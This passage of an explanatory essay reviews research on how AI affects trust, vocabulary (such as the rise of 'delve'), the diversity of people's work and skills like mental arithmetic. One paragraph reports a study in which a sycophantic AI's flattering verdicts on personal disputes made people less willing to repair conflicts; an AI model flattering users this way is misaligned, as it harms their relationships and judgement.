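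Experiments offer firmer evidence of suspicion. *Social Media Clones* (2025) describes one by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people trusted Airbnb profiles less if they thought AI had written them. In another, people trusted the writer of an email less after learning that AI had helped. Suspicion can spill over onto hosts who wrote their profiles without AI. It may also be justified, because a polished email used to show that the writer had made some effort, and now it may not.

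AI advice can also affect relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants read an AI's verdict on a personal dispute, and those who got a flattering verdict were less willing to repair the conflict. The study measured people's intentions, not whether they reconciled. AI may protect trust in some cases. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants' general trust averaged 85 when a human adviser made no mistake, 64 when the adviser made a mistake and had no AI, and 73 after a mistake with one kind of corrective AI. Ratings varied widely within each group, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

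Comparing users with non-users would be especially misleading here, because distrust of people may lead to AI use. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) found that people chose AI guidance more often when they distrusted the available human sources. In survey rounds between March and August 2025, respondents around the world consistently said that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives (CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*), though this may reflect their views of politicians more than their views of AI. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well.

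A randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that people who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised slightly less with other people by the end. The researchers didn't randomise how people saw the chatbot, so lonelier people may have been more inclined to see it as a friend.

The General Social Survey would pick up a change that reached everyone, but its question is whether "most people" can be trusted, and respondents may now count strangers online who could be machines. Someone who has grown wary of those strangers might report less trust while trusting neighbours as much as ever. Every few years, researchers could show the same human-written emails to new samples of people, without mentioning AI, and ask how much they trust the writer. A steady fall in trust would mean that suspicion had spread to honest writers, including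 those who never use AI.

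## Vocabulary after ChatGPT: a drift that may not be a harm

Vocabulary is easier to track than trust, because researchers can count words in dated texts and recordings, while people may mean something different by "trust" from one survey to the next. Since ChatGPT's release, people have written and said some words far more often, the best known being "delve". Researchers have measured this drift better than most changes linked to AI, but whether it has harmed anyone is debatable.

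### Counting surplus words

Statisticians estimated the death toll of the Covid pandemic by projecting how many people would normally have died and counting the deaths above that number. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how common each word would have been in 2024 without AI, leaving out 2023 because AI might already have affected it.

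They measured the surplus in two ways. The gap, which suits common words, is the actual share of abstracts containing a word minus the expected share. For "potential", it was 5.2 percentage points. The ratio, which suits rare words, is the actual share divided by the expected share. For "delves", it was 28.

Vocabulary changes every year, but it changed more in 2024 than at the height of the pandemic. The same calculation gives 190 surplus words for 2021 and 454 for 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all about subject matter, such as "respiratory", while the 2024 words were nearly all about style, such as "crucial" and "notably". A new research topic would hardly make biologists write "notably" more often, so AI is the most plausible cause.

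Kobak's team estimated how many abstracts AI had helped to write by counting those with at least one marker word. A set of ten common words gave a surplus of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. The team concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

The true share is probably much higher, as the word "these" shows. In Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 50% of abstracts from December 2025 contained it, compared with an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points leaves out abstracts that AI edited without adding "these", and abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. The full relationship is

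share edited by AI = (actual share − expected share) ÷ (share among AI-edited abstracts − expected share)

Nobody knows what share of AI-edited abstracts contain the word "these". If all of them do, AI edited 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25% of abstracts. If only 60% do, it edited 0.17 ÷ 0.27, or about 63%. Authors can also delete the words AI overuses. The 2025 study found a surplus of about 20 points in papers from China and 5 in papers from the UK, but native speakers may be better at spotting unnatural words.

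Holzwarth and colleagues get closer to the true share by choosing sets of markers so large that almost every AI-edited text should contain at least one. They estimate that AI had helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% by December 2025. When they count the main text of each paper, their estimate for December 2025 is 89%.

All these estimates depend on the projection, which becomes less reliable each year, and on the assumption that people's own writing habits have hardly changed. A researcher who has started writing "crucial" after reading it in other people's papers would count as an AI user. Holzwarth's team thinks this effect is small, partly because their estimates roughly agree with surveys in which researchers report their own use of AI.

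### From writing to speech

People can paste a chatbot's words into an article, but not into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. The latest version covers 824,634 English-language episodes, or 737,083 hours, from 2017 to April 2026. They kept only episodes that had at least two speakers and were classified as spontaneous by a model trained on human ratings.

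The recordings don't show who used ChatGPT, and speakers pick up words from each other, so the researchers had no unexposed group of people and compared words instead. They had OpenAI's models edit older texts to see which words the models added most. For each of these words, they looked for comparison words that the models use about as often as people do. They excluded the closest synonyms, because if "delve" replaced "explore", a fall in "explore" would exaggerate the rise in "delve". Finally, they combined the comparison words into a weighted average that followed the same course as "delve" for six years before ChatGPT. This average, called a synthetic control, estimates how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

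| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with its synthetic control, 13–18 months after ChatGPT | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is unlikely to be chance. The researchers repeated the analysis on 100 of the comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it, and none departed as far from its own control as "delve" did. The evidence for other podcast categories is weaker, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, use of 28 sped up after its release and use of 8 slowed. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common, while "delve" began to fall in mid-2024, after people had learned to see it as a sign of AI.

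Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, are more cautious. They compared 1,326 podcast episodes from before and after 2022. On average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23% more common, while their synonyms became about 3% more common, a rise that could be chance. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure in the larger study, but only from about three uses per million words to four, too few to rule out chance. "Realm", another word supposedly common in ChatGPT's writing, became less common.

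They also point out that many of these words were already becoming more common, so AI may only have sped up an existing trend. Yakura's team tested for this by treating earlier dates as ChatGPT's launch. The words showed no acceleration until the test period included the real launch, which makes a long-running trend an unlikely explanation. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar contrast in written news, where words associated with AI became more common but matched comparison words did not.

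An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that speakers pick up words directly from chatbots. Each person played a picture game with an AI that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about the AI's vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts more than a few minutes.

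People who never use AI can also pick up the words from colleagues, podcasts or articles. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network in which a word spreads from one central source to people who have no direct contact with that source. Nobody has yet traced this path among real speakers. Comparing words captures this indirect spread because it measures everyone's speech, but it would miss any change that affected the comparison words equally.

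### What would make the drift harmful

These results show a change in vocabulary but not yet a loss, whether we compare people with their own past or with a world without ChatGPT. The drift could be harmful if it makes people worse at something they value for its own sake, if they would not have chosen it if they had decided together, if it is hard to reverse, or if it removes variety that others depend on.

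Mental arithmetic after calculators is a useful comparison, because people do seem to have lost skill. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie's *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students* reports a 25–40% fall over 20 years in how quickly and accurately students in Canada and Northern Ireland solved problems such as 34 + 17. Calculators may not be the only cause, since schools changed what they taught and universities probably admitted a wider range of students.

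A drift does more harm when it erodes something people value for its own sake. Few people care whether they say "delve" or "explore", but many care about sounding like themselves. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Those who had AI write much of the text were more likely to find their essay uncreative and not in their own voice, and more likely to avoid taking a side. But participants chose how much to use AI, so people with little to say may have relied on it most. Even if AI did cause these effects, they come from handing over the writing, not from picking up a word from a chatbot. Mental arithmetic gives some people pleasure, but most only want the answer, so by this standard its decline is a small harm.

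The change in vocabulary could still hurt people who used these words all along. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) analyses nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Essays improved after ChatGPT came out, especially those from international applicants, but admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected AI had written. Applicants who have always used words like "intricate" may now have a reason to avoid them.

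**A change people would not have chosen together.** The participants in the picture game didn't notice the change, so they can't have chosen it, but they might not have objected to it either. Researchers could ask people how much they would pay for everyone to stop, as economists have done with TikTok. The choice about calculators was more deliberate. According to The Conversation, the UK government announced in 2012 that it intended to ban them from primary classrooms because pupils used them too much and too soon. Governments could have kept calculators out of schools but mostly decided not to, which is about as close to a collective choice as a drift usually gets.

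Speakers dropped "delve" within about two years of taking it up. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that the new version contained "delve" were about 380 times those for the original, but GPT-5 used the word less often than the human authors had. The reversal was therefore easy partly because OpenAI's models changed, and people might find it harder to drop a habit that AI companies kept reinforcing.

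Arithmetic is harder to bring back. An adult can relearn multiplication tables in a few weeks, but restoring the skill across a country requires changing the curriculum and waiting for pupils to grow up. CTV News reports that the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, wants a compulsory multiplication check by the end of Grade 4, when pupils are 9 or 10. The difficulty of reversing a change matters only if something has been lost.

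### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

Loss of variety is the most serious of the four possibilities, because people can do better individually while the group loses something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) looks for this loss in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. The programs were submitted between 2019 and mid-2026.

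Many of these programs set a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 92% did.

Burtch then measured how much programs in the same competition differed in wording and in approach. The average difference in wording was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 when ChatGPT came out, and the trend since then implies a fall of about 0.07. Burtch found no significant change in approach. The likely reason is that programmers tell an AI which method to use but let it choose the names and the seed, so their work becomes more similar only in the parts they delegate.

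The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than it sounds. The plausible range for the change in their diversity includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Competitions with more signs of AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches. Kaggle rewards people for beating everyone else, so programmers in an ordinary office may have less reason than Kaggle competitors to try something different.

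Experiments on creative tasks do find that ideas become more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that ideas people produced with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a large effect. This may not contradict Burtch, because someone who asks a chatbot for a story idea is delegating the idea itself.

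Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether people are becoming more alike. Researchers often have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculate how close the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some versions of this measure mostly track text length. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives on Reddit began to write more alike after ChatGPT came out. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the effect remained. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and the measure had registered this as a change in what they said.

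*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers in five fields and found that the topics of biomedical papers seemed to converge faster after 2022. Most of the change came from journals adding standard statements about licences and authors' contributions. The variety of words within papers showed no significant break in 2022 in any field. Of the 14,484 common words tested, 1,066, or about 7%, had shifted. Bekkerman and colleagues call the number of affected words negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers, but most of those must be very rare.

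The loss of variety in vocabulary so far seems unimportant. Papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers now use the marker words about as often as papers from English-speaking countries do. This may help authors whose English used to count against them. Calculators didn't remove any useful variety, because everyone should get the same answer to 34 + 17.

Variety matters more when people rely on each other to make different mistakes. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of good loan applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same AI model and so make the same mistakes, all three reject one in ten. Each bank is as accurate as before, so a study of any one of them would find no harm.

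### When a lost skill is merely obsolete

Many skills disappear because people no longer need them. Few people can use a slide rule, and hardly anyone regrets it, because the time they would have spent learning it went into something else. On this view, a fall in unassisted performance is harmful only if people still have to perform unassisted. Studies described in The Conversation also found little difference in test performance between pupils who used calculators and those who did not, so calculators may have done them little harm.

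Critics can reply that a skill is obsolete only while the tool remains available and reliable. A nurse whose calculator has a flat battery still has to work out the dose. A nurse who mistypes a number and has no feel for arithmetic may not notice that the answer is ten times too high.

But people accept this risk with almost everything they use, and few learn to grow food in case the shops close. It makes more sense to compare the effort of keeping a skill with the harm of being without it. Suppose keeping a skill takes 20 hours of practice a year, and an unskilled person loses 4 hours each day the tool is unavailable. Practice then saves time only if the tool fails on more than five days a year. Where a failure would be rare but disastrous, it may be enough for a few people to keep the skill. A hospital needs some staff who can calculate a dose by hand, but perhaps not all.

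This is a good answer for calculators, which are cheap, work offline and break one at a time, so a colleague usually has another. It works less well for AI. Most people use models that run on a few companies' servers, so an outage affects all of a company's users at once. People can run some models on their own computers, but even when the model is working they still need the skill to catch its mistakes, as doctors do when their software overlooks some polyps.

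The comparison also leaves out what one person's skill is worth to others. Each doctor could reasonably decide that searching for polyps unaided is no longer worth practising, and the hospital could end up with nobody able to do it. Hospitals would have to decide how many doctors should keep the skill and pay them for their practice time.
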